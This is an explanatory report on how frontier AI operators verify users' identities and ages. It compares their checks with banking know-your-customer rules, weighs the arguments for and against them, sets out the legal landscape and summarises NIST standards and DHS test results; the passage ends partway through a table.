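# Identity verification for users of frontier AI chatbots, and what it lets the operator control

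## What it means for an AI company to know its users

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run large AI models on their own computers and offer access to them over the internet. Most people use the models through a chatbot such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, while programmers and businesses connect their own software. The operator is the company that runs a model and decides who may use it, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of its day. For years an email address or phone number, plus a payment card for the paid plans, was enough to open an account. Since 2025 some operators have also asked some users for a passport or driver's licence, a live selfie, or proof that a business is registered and that the applicant may act for it.

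Operators ask users to verify their identity because an account doesn't reliably identify one person. One person can hold several accounts, many people can share one, and someone who loses an account for misuse can open another with a new email address. An operator that knows who is using an account can, in principle, count usage per person, open risky features to people with a good reason to use them, turn away people it isn't allowed to serve, and keep banned users from returning.

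### The model from banking

Banks have done something similar for decades under the name know-your-customer, or KYC. When a small import firm applies for an account, the bank identifies it by recording its name, address and registration number, then verifies those details against documents or a public registry. Since a firm can be a front, the bank also looks for its beneficial owners, the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it. Then it rates the risk. A firm with local owners and an obvious source of income gets the ordinary checks. If the money is hard to trace, or the owners are in a country on an international watch list, the bank investigates further, a step called enhanced due diligence. Once the account is open, the bank monitors it and reports suspicious activity to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*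 (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists these steps as legal duties of US financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury, enforces them.

Checking an ID is a small part of knowing a customer. A bank can learn who a customer is from a genuine passport, but very little about what the customer will do, so it must also rate the customer's risk and monitor their activity.

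According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting then rose sharply, and so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money across days and accounts, which is known as structuring. Others hid behind shell companies. An AI operator that adopts the banks' method faces much the same problem, because users can spread suspicious requests over many accounts. The banking system is also expensive, with one estimate putting the worldwide cost of financial-crime compliance in 2022 at $274.1 billion.

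BlueDot Impact, which publishes introductions to AI safety, has sketched how the steps might apply to AI companies. The operator would check an ID or a photo, ask what the customer wants the model for, decide what would count as suspicious use by that customer, watch requests and answers for it, and report serious cases to the police. BlueDot's example is a security firm that looks for weaknesses in a bank's systems in order to fix them. An operator might reasonably help that firm but refuse the same help to an unknown entity in North Korea.

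The analogy is disputed. The libertarian Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* breaks the case for mandatory KYC into four premises: some class of transactions carries a higher risk of crime, other remedies fall short, firms can recognise such a transaction precisely, and detection leads to enforcement. Unlike a large cash deposit, "cyber-related" work with an AI model is not easy to recognise, and Cato expects that a nervous government would apply the rules to a lot of routine work and drive businesses away from the field. Cato prefers stiffer penalties, better-funded enforcement and better security practice.

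OpenAI starts from the same ambiguity but reaches a different conclusion. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone patching software or someone planning to attack it. Because the wording is the same in both cases, OpenAI considers who is asking. This is a fairly strong argument for checking people who want unusual capabilities, but a much weaker one for checking everyone who uses a chatbot. Cato itself allows that KYC may make sense for early access to state-of-the-art systems in critical areas.

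### Identity, login, age and personhood

Identity verification establishes that a claimed identity is real and belongs to the person or organisation presenting it. Operators also use several other checks that feel similar for the user but establish different facts.

Authentication establishes at each login that the person logging in is the account holder. OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity researchers combines it with identity verification. Individual members must pass a government ID check and log in with a passkey (a cryptographic login credential) that is tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Existing members have until 1 October 2026 to comply, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. OpenAI uses the ID check to establish whose account it is. Without the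 passkey requirement, a thief with the researcher's password could use the researcher's privileges even though the ID on file was genuine.

An age check establishes only whether the user is old enough. Anthropic says in *Age assurance on Claude* that it receives a pass or a fail and never sees the ID or the image. OpenAI first estimates a ChatGPT user's age from signals such as how old the account is and when it is active, according to Huxiu's *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026), a Chinese report on the new checks. An adult mistaken for a minor can show an ID and a live selfie to Persona, an outside verification company, and OpenAI learns only that the person is an adult.

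Persona also runs the identity check for Claude. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that Persona holds the ID and the selfie, but Anthropic can open the record when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. So two people can show the same kind of passport to the same vendor, and one operator can look up the user's name while the other receives only a "yes". The fact that a chatbot scans faces does not by itself mean that its operator knows who its users are.

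Proof of personhood shows that a living human is behind an account, and in stricter versions that this person has not already registered, without necessarily revealing a name. Sidhu (2026), in *Why proving personhood is the new standard for identity verification*, argues for it on the grounds that AI-generated identities are getting past traditional checks. A strict version could stop one person from running a thousand automated accounts, but it would not show the operator whether that person works for a company under sanctions.

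### What the operator sees on each route

How much an operator knows also depends on how the user reached the model.

In a consumer app, the user has an account directly with the operator, which can know a great deal about that account without verifying anything. Grok, for example, is a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 and later renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, as IBTimes UK reported in *Oregon and Virginia Sue Elon Musk's SpaceX Under Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). When someone signs in to Grok with an account on the social network X, SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* allow the company to import their profile, date of birth, location and post history. These details can tell the company a lot about the user, but a date of birth that the user typed into a form is still unverified.

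Developers' software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). Each request carries a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account to bill but may not identify the caller. According to *The Gemini API key abuse fix is here*, a post by the cloud consultancy DoiT, a standard key for Google's Gemini API identifies a project, not a caller. Google is replacing these keys with ones bound to a service account, which is an identity for a piece of software. Google sometimes checks the payer's identity. In *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user named Prepmind_AI asked why every request was failing. The reply confirmed that prepaid credit stays frozen while an identity check on the billing account is pending.

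With an enterprise contract, the operator knows the organisation and usually leaves it to identify its own employees. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* contains the same clause for customers who get Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud marketplace. These customers have their accounts with Amazon, which also bills them, but Anthropic can still request this information.

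The last way to reach a frontier model is through another company's product, such as a writing tool or a customer-service bot. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for enterprises let a customer build the model into a product and offer it to end users, who may in turn build something for users of their own, so two companies can stand between SpaceXSI and the person typing. SpaceXSI has no contract with any of these users.

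Suppose a company buys API access and puts a free chat box on its website, with no login, and five thousand strangers use it in a day. The operator sees five thousand conversations from a single customer, whose business registration it may have checked carefully. If one visitor asks for help breaking into a hospital's network, the operator can refuse that request or cut off the company and all its other visitors, but it can't block only that visitor. This is pooled anonymous access, in which many people use a model through one intermediary's account and the operator cannot tell them apart.

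### From computing power to chatbots

The first detailed KYC proposal for frontier AI covered companies that rent out computing power, chiefly the big cloud providers, rather than chatbot operators. In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require KYC from these companies. They were concerned about who was training powerful models. US export rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese customer could rent the same chips through the cloud without any formal oversight. Under the proposal, a provider would verify any customer whose project approached a set amount of computation, identify the customer's owners, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government.

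That scheme has some advantages that a chatbot operator lacks. Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can tell when a customer nears the threshold without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at roughly the computation used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which would have caught only a handful of projects. A chatbot operator has far more customers. In April 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that some 800 million people used its systems. The amount someone uses a chatbot is also a poor guide to danger, since one answer about a pathogen may matter more than a million about homework. Egan and Heim explicitly limited their paper to the development of AI systems and left the computing power that runs finished models for later work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) extends their idea by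 having cloud providers log usage under each customer's identity and deny unverified customers computing power above the legal thresholds.

The operators themselves introduced checks on the users of finished models. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an ID check that organisations using its API could pass to get access to advanced models. Each ID could originally be used to verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which offers verified security professionals help that its safeguards might otherwise block. It added more tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

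Also in April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a photo ID and a selfie. A spokesperson said the request went to a small number of accounts whose activity suggested fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. This was the check that drew public attention, probably because it reached ordinary subscribers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* called Claude the first major AI chatbot to verify identity and said that ChatGPT and Gemini had no such requirement.

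### Where the operators stand in late 2026

OpenAI, like Anthropic, asks users for ID. By April, it had already been checking the IDs of API customers for a year. By July, OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* was telling users in general that the company occasionally asks for a government ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services, and that it makes no exceptions. The rule for developers has tightened too. As of October, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* allows each individual to verify one account or organisation, and does not mention being able to verify another after 90 days. Some products require business verification, some an ID, and some both. An applicant who fails keeps whatever access they already had.

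Anthropic now verifies businesses as well as individuals, still only "for a few use cases". Its new privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business and API customers, as Techzine noted in *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. Those customers fall under the commercial terms. The policy's wording would allow an ID check on almost any consumer, but Anthropic's stated practice is narrower. A spokesperson quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) said that it concerned a small subset of users with flagged accounts, who could use the check to appeal instead of being suspended outright.

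Google concentrates its checks on organisations and on its most sensitive models. Under Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which gives defenders such as governments and hospitals early access to cybersecurity models, Google runs background checks on applicants and forbids them to share or resell access. Partners must authenticate each user and track what their employees do. On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, and released it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. By 10 November, Google had opened another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to paying developers and businesses, as Kovacs reported in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (2026).

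SpaceXSI's enterprise terms, in the version of 27 October 2026, make a business that builds on Grok responsible for what its users do. The business must hold them to rules at least as protective as SpaceXSI's and promptly cut off an offender when SpaceXSI reasonably asks. To cut off an offender, the business must be able to tell its users apart, which it cannot do if its chat box has no login.

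## Sorting users by risk and choosing whom to verify

An operator with hundreds of millions of accounts can't investigate each one the way a bank investigates a new business customer, so it has to sort accounts by risk and then decide which users to ask for ID. It sorts them mostly by information it already has: who pays the bill, what contract they signed, what they want the model to do, and how the account has been used so far.

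### Four classes of user

Operators classify accounts differently, but a few classes cover most of them. An ordinary subscriber uses the chatbot under the consumer terms, and the operator has an email address or phone number and perhaps a payment card. The card shows that someone can pay, but not that the user owns it. A developer has an API key and a billing account, and may have passed an organisation check to use certain models. An enterprise buyer has signed a contract, so the operator can look the company up in a public registry and ask the signatory for proof that they are authorised to act for it.

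Users are classed as high-risk for what they do, whatever type of account they have. They either ask for a restricted capability, which the operator blocks for ordinary accounts and opens to approved ones, or behave suspiciously, for instance by opening a string of accounts or repeatedly trying to get past the model's safeguards. The class includes plenty of honest people, such as someone who tests the security of hospital networks for a living and wants help that could do a lot of damage if misused.

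| User class | What places an account there | What a verified name leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subscriber | Consumer sign-up, sometimes a payment card | Whether anyone else uses the account, and what the person will ask for next |
| Developer | API key, billing account, sometimes a verified organisation | Who sends requests through the developer's software, and why |
| Enterprise buyer | Contract, business registration, proof of the signatory's authority | Which employee is asking, and whether the employer knows |
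| High-risk user | Request for a restricted capability, professional role, suspicious behaviour | Whether the stated purpose is true, and whether the owner of a target system has agreed to the test |

One account can include users in different risk classes. A bank with 20,000 staff may hold a single enterprise contract that covers a dozen employees whose job is to attack the bank's own systems to find weaknesses. If the operator gives the whole contract one risk rating, it either burdens the other staff with checks meant for these testers or gives the testers no extra scrutiny.

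A verified name doesn't reveal a user's intent in any of the four classes, just as it doesn't reveal a bank customer's. Verification may still change what people do, because a user who has shown a passport has more to lose. *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, a note from the research firm Forrester, lists deterrence and easier tracking of each user's activity among the expected benefits for Anthropic. These are an analyst's expectations, given without data, but neither benefit requires the operator to guess what a user wants.

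### Asking everyone, or only those who want more

The simplest rule is to ask everyone for ID at sign-up. The operator then doesn't have to predict who is dangerous, and it can link each account to a person from the first day. But most chatbot use is trivial. Forrester gives the example of asking for a summary of a sports team's strategy, which is about as sensitive as a web search, and people can search the web without logging in. Forrester expects some users to respond to ID checks by switching to chatbots without them or running a model on their own computers. Abusers have the strongest reason to leave, so a universal check could drive them to services that don't monitor them.

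Another rule is to verify only people who want extra access. OpenAI does this with its organisation check for developers and its programme for security professionals. Applicants decide whether the extra access is worth showing a passport, and those who fail the check keep their ordinary access. But the rule protects only what the operator thought to restrict, so a fraudster can still use the ordinary chatbot to write convincing scam emails without being verified.

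An operator can also wait to verify a user until the account looks suspicious. Anthropic combines this rule with the previous one. According to Forrester, Anthropic may ask Claude users for ID when they open certain capabilities, during a routine integrity check, or for other safety and compliance reasons. The company hasn't specified the use cases, which makes the check harder for abusers to avoid, but honest users also can't tell in advance what will trigger it.

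### Why most flagged users are innocent

When abuse is rare, most of the accounts flagged for an ID check can be honest, even if the software doing the flagging is rarely wrong about honest accounts. Suppose an operator has 10 million accounts, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are abusive. Its software flags 80% of the abusive accounts and, by mistake, 1% of the rest. Because honest accounts outnumber abusive ones by 999 to 1, the software flags 99,900 honest accounts and 8,000 abusive ones. The operator therefore asks 107,900 people for ID, and only about 7% of them are abusive.

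Some honest people will also fail the check, perhaps because they have an expired passport, a poor camera or no suitable document. Forrester reports that Anthropic allows further attempts after a blurry photo or a technical fault, so the relevant failure rate is the one after retries. If that rate is 5% (another invented figure), the operator locks out about 5,000 honest users. The table compares this with a universal check and with a better flag.

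| Rule | People asked for ID | Abusive share of those asked | Honest people locked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at sign-up | 10,000,000 | 0.1% | about 499,500 |
| Flagged accounts, with 1% of honest accounts flagged by mistake | 107,900 | 7.4% | about 5,000 |
| Flagged accounts, with 0.1% of honest accounts flagged by mistake | 17,990 | 44.5% | about 500 |

The universal check reaches the 2,000 abusers whom the flag misses, but it also locks out almost 495,000 more honest people, or roughly 247 for each extra abuser. If the operator instead reduces mistaken flags from 1% to 0.1%, it reaches the same 8,000 abusers as before and locks out a tenth as many honest users. On these numbers, an operator should probably improve its flag before it widens its check.

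However, an abuser with a valid passport can pass the check, so the table shows the most that each rule could achieve. The harm to honest users also depends on what the operator would have done without the check. If it would have suspended every flagged account, asking for ID spares about 94,900 honest people from suspension, but if it would have left those accounts alone, the check causes all 5,000 lockouts.

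### When software estimates the user's age

Some operators also ask for proof of age when their software predicts that a user is a minor. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT on 20 January 2026. The model uses how long an account has existed, when it is active, how its use changes over time, and the user's stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about. The software can override a user's stated date of birth.

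Since August, OpenAI has automatically moved anyone it estimates to be under 18 into a teen version of ChatGPT (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The account stays active, but with less graphic violence, no romantic roleplay and some limits on features. An adult in the teen version can stay there without proving their age, or leave by passing an age check run by Persona. Persona checks a selfie or ID, deletes it within seven days, and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age.

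Adults who don't want software to infer their age from their behaviour can verify it instead, if their account is eligible. Once they do, OpenAI stops running the prediction on that account. Verification isn't very private, though, because it requires showing a face or an ID to Persona.

OpenAI designed its age-prediction system to treat users as minors when it is unsure of their age, according to OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction*. This protects more teenagers but also mistakes more adults for minors. Soon after the launch, adults were complaining that ChatGPT had put them in teen mode, as described in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

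Evidence on how often either mistake happens is limited. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system took minors for adults about 12% of the time. That figure is second-hand and predates the teen version. There is no comparable figure for adults taken for minors. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, complained in August that OpenAI had published neither error rate, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

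The missing figure matters because of the same base-rate problem. Suppose a million of the invented operator's 10 million users are minors. A 12% error rate would leave 120,000 of them in the adult version, and nobody would ask them for proof because the software had classified them as adults. If the software also misclassified just 2% of the 9 million adults, it would put 180,000 adults in the teen version.

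An adult mistaken for a minor loses some features on ChatGPT but loses access to the whole account on Claude. Claude is only for adults, so Anthropic has no teen version to offer. It disables a suspected minor's account and restores it after the user passes an age check with another outside company, Yoti. Neither system does much against other kinds of misuse, because an adult fraudster can easily pass an age check.

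### Tying the check to the model

All of these rules except the universal check require the operator to judge what a user is like or is asking for. The operator can instead judge the model and set the same conditions for everyone who uses it. Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The lowest tier is for learning, and people may anonymously use its systems, which are deliberately limited in capability. The middle tier is for research and development, and its conditions tighten as capability rises, from open download under a licence to registration, identity verification and usage records. The top tier holds the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations may use them, for approved purposes, and the provider logs every use.

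Four ratings decide where a system belongs. They cover its capability, its autonomy, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and a combination of its declared purpose and the evidence that it is safe. Each rating points to tier 1, 2 or 3, and the system goes into the highest:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A coding assistant with a middling capability rating of 2 reaches level 3 on Toh and Jain's 0-to-4 autonomy scale if it can work for long periods with authority to act on outside systems. That pushes it towards the top tier, and its developer can't lower the tier by calling it a teaching tool, because a declared purpose can only raise it.

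Toh and Jain also express the breadth of access as a number X, where 0 means no access and 1 means that anyone can download the system anonymously. X may not exceed a ceiling B. B falls or stays level as capability, autonomy or the possible consequences increase, and it rises or stays level as evidence of safety improves. They give no values for B and their curves are illustrative, so a regulator would still have to decide how much access to allow for each system.

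The scheme protects the anonymity of people who use weak models better than a flagging rule does, because no suspicious pattern can trigger an ID request. It is far stricter than current practice for users of strong models. A student today can ask a frontier chatbot a homework question with little more than an email address, but under the scheme would have to use a weaker model or go through a vetted organisation.

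This strictness makes more sense for open-weight models, which Toh and Jain mainly have in mind. Anyone can download and run these models, so the developer can't monitor use or withdraw access afterwards. The operator of a hosted chatbot can do both, so it has less need to vet everyone beforehand. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish powerful models regardless. They would have regulators or an independent standards body decide the tiers, so that an operator couldn't rate its own product as low-risk.

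### The argument for keeping ordinary use private

The Cato Institute objects to legally requiring operators to collect identities, outside a few narrow cases. It reconstructs the case for a mandate as eight premises, including the four already mentioned. Cato agrees with supporters of a mandate on one, that people may generally do business as they like and decide for themselves what records to keep, but disputes the other seven.

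Defining risky cybersecurity work by what a model can do, instead of by subject, is a good reply to Cato's doubt that regulators could separate it from routine work. If an operator tests a model and finds that it can break into networks unaided, the operator can restrict that ability and leave everyday patching open to all.

Cato adds that nobody has rigorously tested whether the other remedies it prefers, such as stiffer penalties, fall short. But a penalty deters only people who expect the police to find them, and the police are less likely to find someone who uses an anonymous account. Some of these remedies may therefore work better with identification.

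The next premise is that the authorities need detailed information about customers to enforce the law. Cato reports that in a single year, the US reporting regime for banks cost $59 billion in compliance and produced 28 million reports, which led to 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, or one for about every 100,000 reports. Congress ordered the Treasury in 1994 to cut one type of report by at least 30%, and in 2001 Congress found that the volume was again getting in the way of law enforcement. These figures are strong evidence against mass reporting, though they cover only one agency's investigations and can't show how much crime the rules deterred. They are also less relevant to an operator that keeps its records to itself, because it can close an account the same day it finds misuse, while a bank's report is useless until an official acts on it.

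Cato's best objection is that a criminal's request can look the same as a legitimate one. In its example, two people ask for help mapping which services on a network can be reached from outside. One is looking for weaknesses on behalf of a group of rural hospitals, and the other belongs to a ransomware crew. If the operator asks what they are doing, the honest user tells the truth and the criminal claims to work for a hospital. A mandate would then mostly sort users by how honest they are about their purpose. Criminals could also switch to other companies or run an open-weight model on their own hardware.

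An operator can ask for things that are harder to invent than a story, such as a registered business, an employer who confirms the job and the hospitals' written permission. A determined crew could still forge these or recruit someone who has them, but forgery takes time and money, which the crew loses when the operator closes the account. These checks work best for capabilities that open-weight models don't yet have, because they achieve much less once anyone can download an equivalent model.

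Cato rejects another premise, that operators will collect only what they need and won't misuse it. A security firm's descriptions of its work could expose its clients' unfixed weaknesses, and the combined records of thousands of such firms would give a thief a list of targets. Researchers and journalists who study attacks might stop asking questions if they thought the government could read them. The law could limit what operators collect and how long they keep it, and Cato's warning is about a regime without such limits. But banks must keep comparable records for five years, and Cato thinks regulators would push AI companies toward similar record-keeping.

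The last two premises are that detection leads to enforcement and that enforcement serves the public. Cato replies that many offenders live where US subpoenas have little force, and that understaffed agencies may pursue start-ups instead, which would entrench the largest AI companies. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because an operator can refuse service to a foreign criminal without a subpoena. The second is harder to dismiss. Exempting less capable systems would help small companies, except those with powerful models.

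Together, these objections make a strong case against a broad mandate for operators to monitor customers and report to the government. They are much weaker against a voluntary check on people who ask for a specific dangerous capability. Cato accepts checks for early access, so the dispute is over how much further checks should extend.

### What the law requires

Neither the EU's code for advanced AI nor the most prominent bills in the US Congress would create the mandate that Cato fears. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for AI companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such providers. Signatories promise to adopt safety measures appropriate to their models. The Future of Life Institute's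 online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* gives "limiting API access to vetted users" as one example of releasing a model in stages. The chapter lists staged release alongside filtering and monitoring, and a company can choose other measures.

A voluntary check can still acquire legal force. Both the EU Code and a California law, SB-53, call on the largest developers to write down how they manage severe risks. Under SB-53, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own document (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). An operator that promised in this document to vet certain users might therefore have to do so. But it is doubtful how often this would matter. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve companies' documents and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions. They add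 that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation.

The GUARD Act comes closer than any other bill in the US Congress to requiring a universal check. It would require age verification for everyone who uses an AI chatbot, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. It would also ban AI companions for minors. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to the law firm Covington. IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* notes that ticking a box or typing a date of birth wouldn't be enough, and that the bill defines chatbots broadly enough to include homework tools and customer-service systems. In that form, the law would replace OpenAI's practice of asking only the users its software flags. The check would establish a user's age but not necessarily their name. If the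 bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The main House bill on severe AI risks, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The requirements Saxena lists don't include vetting users. The Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write that it is still unclear what AI legislation the Democrats will pursue, and they think the states may act before Congress does.

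## Checking an identity and keeping it tied to the account

An operator that asks users for ID usually leaves the check to an outside company. That company has to work out which person the applicant claims to be, whether the evidence is genuine, and whether it belongs to the applicant. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls these steps resolution, validation and verification. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) set detailed rules for each. The rules are for US federal agencies and don't bind chatbot operators, but they are a useful standard for judging an operator's check.

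### One check from start to finish

Suppose Anthropic asks a Claude subscriber named Maria to verify her identity. She begins by photographing her driver's licence with her phone. Anthropic accepts original passports, driver's licences and national identity cards from most countries, as long as the document is legible, undamaged and unexpired and has her photo. It refuses student cards, employee badges, bank cards and temporary paper IDs. It also refuses photocopies, scans and screenshots, which makes sense because a copy hides the features that are hard to forge, and because a thief may have only a picture of Maria's licence.

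Anthropic's refusal of digital IDs, such as a licence stored on a phone, is harder to explain. NIST accepts mobile driver's licences as evidence, and it gives its top grade only to documents with data the issuer has signed cryptographically. These signatures are much harder to forge than print. Perhaps Anthropic wants a single procedure that works in most countries.

Next, the software tests whether the licence is genuine. It checks that the layout is right for that type of licence, and looks for security features such as holograms and for signs of tampering. If the licence has a barcode, NIST's rules require the checker to compare it with the printed text. That comparison would catch someone who had altered the printed date of birth but not the barcode.

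Maria then takes a selfie. The liveness check tests whether the selfie comes from a live person in front of the camera and not from a picture, mask or generated video. Passive systems analyse an ordinary selfie, while active ones ask her to blink or turn her head, for example. The software also scores how similar the selfie is to the photo on the licence, and counts the faces as a match if the score is above a set threshold.

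So far the checker knows only that the card looks genuine and that Maria looks like the person on it. To find out whether the state issued that licence, it has to check with the state's motor vehicle department or a database that draws on official records. NIST requires this lookup, along with a search of death records. It also recommends checking whether the applicant's phone number has recently moved to another device, and whether the same device appears repeatedly in other applications. Anthropic's help page doesn't specify which databases Persona searches for Claude.

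A checker can also compare Maria's face with every face it has already enrolled, to see whether she has registered under another name. NIST allows at most one false match per 1,000 searches, and a person must review any match before the checker turns someone away. An operator that verified a million people could face up to 1,000 false matches and still meet the standard.

Finally, the checker returns a result to the operator. If Maria fails and runs out of attempts, she can ask Anthropic to review her case. NIST also requires the checker to notify her at a confirmed postal address or phone number (an email address is enough at the lowest level), so that she finds out if someone else has verified in her name. Passing isn't always enough to get access. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI also considers other signals, including device health, before deciding on access to its cybersecurity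 programme.

### Checking an organisation

To verify an organisation, the operator checks its records and then a person who acts for it. Anthropic asks for the organisation's legal name, address and business registration number. The checker can look these up in a public registry, and a wrong number is enough to fail the check. The person applying also shows a photo ID and may have to take a selfie, as Maria did.

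Establishing that the applicant may act for the organisation is harder. Anyone can copy a registration number from a public registry, so a real company and a real passport don't show that the passport holder works there. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for security professionals who want fewer restrictions, describes some checks for this connection. An owner or administrator of the organisation's Claude account must submit the application, using an email address at the organisation's own domain if it has one. A customer that reaches Claude through a cloud provider must run a command in its cloud account to show that the applicant administers it. An outsider would struggle to pass either check, but an employee acting without permission might pass both.

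Anthropic asks for more evidence when the work is riskier. A small security-testing firm that lacks the usual industry credentials must have been registered for at least a year, have public information about its services, and employ at least two certified testers. It also needs a recent contract, test report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as on a certificate issuer's website, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

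The one-year rule excludes newly formed shell companies. But Anthropic's list doesn't include the beneficial owners, whom a bank would want to identify, so a front company that waits a year and does some real business might still pass. NIST's guidelines don't help here because they cover only human beings.

### What the assurance levels mean

NIST grades identity checks by identity assurance level (IAL). A higher level requires better evidence, and a service is supposed to choose its level according to the harm an impostor could do.

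| Level | Evidence | How the applicant shows that it is theirs |
|---|---|---|
| No identity proofing | None | No check |
| IAL1 | One document or account record | A code sent to a confirmed address, a login to a related account, or a face comparison |
| IAL2 | Two pieces, at least one of them strong, or a single piece of the top grade | Similar methods with stricter conditions, usually applied to every piece |
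| IAL3 | The same as IAL2 | In front of a trained agent, on site or at a supervised kiosk, with a biometric sample kept on file |

NIST's 2017 edition required no identity check at Identity Assurance Level 1 (IAL1). *Identity Verification* (Cruz Cain, 2026), presented to Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office, still lists that rule in its table. The current edition requires evidence of identity at IAL1, so a vendor's claim to meet "IAL1" is meaningful only if it names the edition.

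Anthropic doesn't claim any of these levels for its check. Maria's licence and selfie would probably meet the evidence requirement for IAL1 but not IAL2, which needs a second piece of evidence or a document with a verifiable digital signature. A passport with a chip could meet the IAL2 requirement on its own if the checker read the chip and confirmed the signature.

Even IAL2 doesn't keep out every fraudster. According to Cruz Cain, suspected fraudulent accounts passed the IAL2 process of Login.gov, the US government's shared login service. Login.gov's anti-fraud team investigated the accounts, found signs of fraud, and concluded that the service needed another layer of verification. Cruz Cain doesn't say how many accounts were involved, so the case can't be used to estimate how often fraud gets through.

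### How often the checks are wrong

An identity check can wrongly accept someone, such as a person with a forged licence, or wrongly reject an honest applicant. The false acceptance rate is the share of fraudulent attempts that pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that fail. A stricter threshold lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate, so either rate is hard to interpret without the other.

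The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested the steps separately in a series called the Remote Identity Validation Rally. Of these steps, face matching had the best results. The test used 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten of the 16 systems met the minimum standards and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Three systems failed to match genuine users with their own IDs more than half the time.

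The low false match rates depend on who the impostor is. When DHS used impostors who were demographically similar to the real owner, the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher, and only seven of the 16 systems kept it to an acceptable level. This test is probably the better guide to fraud, since a thief with many stolen passports would pick one whose photo looked like them.

Liveness checks varied more. Of 12 passive systems, only one met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system let through 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of real people and took 2.3 seconds. One of the six active systems stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of real people. Another met all the minimum standards but took users 23 seconds on average.

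Document checks did worst. DHS tested seven systems on IDs from Maryland and California and on forgeries, and five accepted too many forgeries (Biometric Update, *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*). One system refused more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the forgeries. The system that refused the fewest genuine documents, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* identifies that system as Incode's. An operator that takes IDs from most of the world's countries must recognise many more designs than those of two US states.

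| Step | NIST's limit on false acceptance | NIST's limit on false rejection | One of the better DHS results (false acceptance, false rejection) |
|---|---|---|---|
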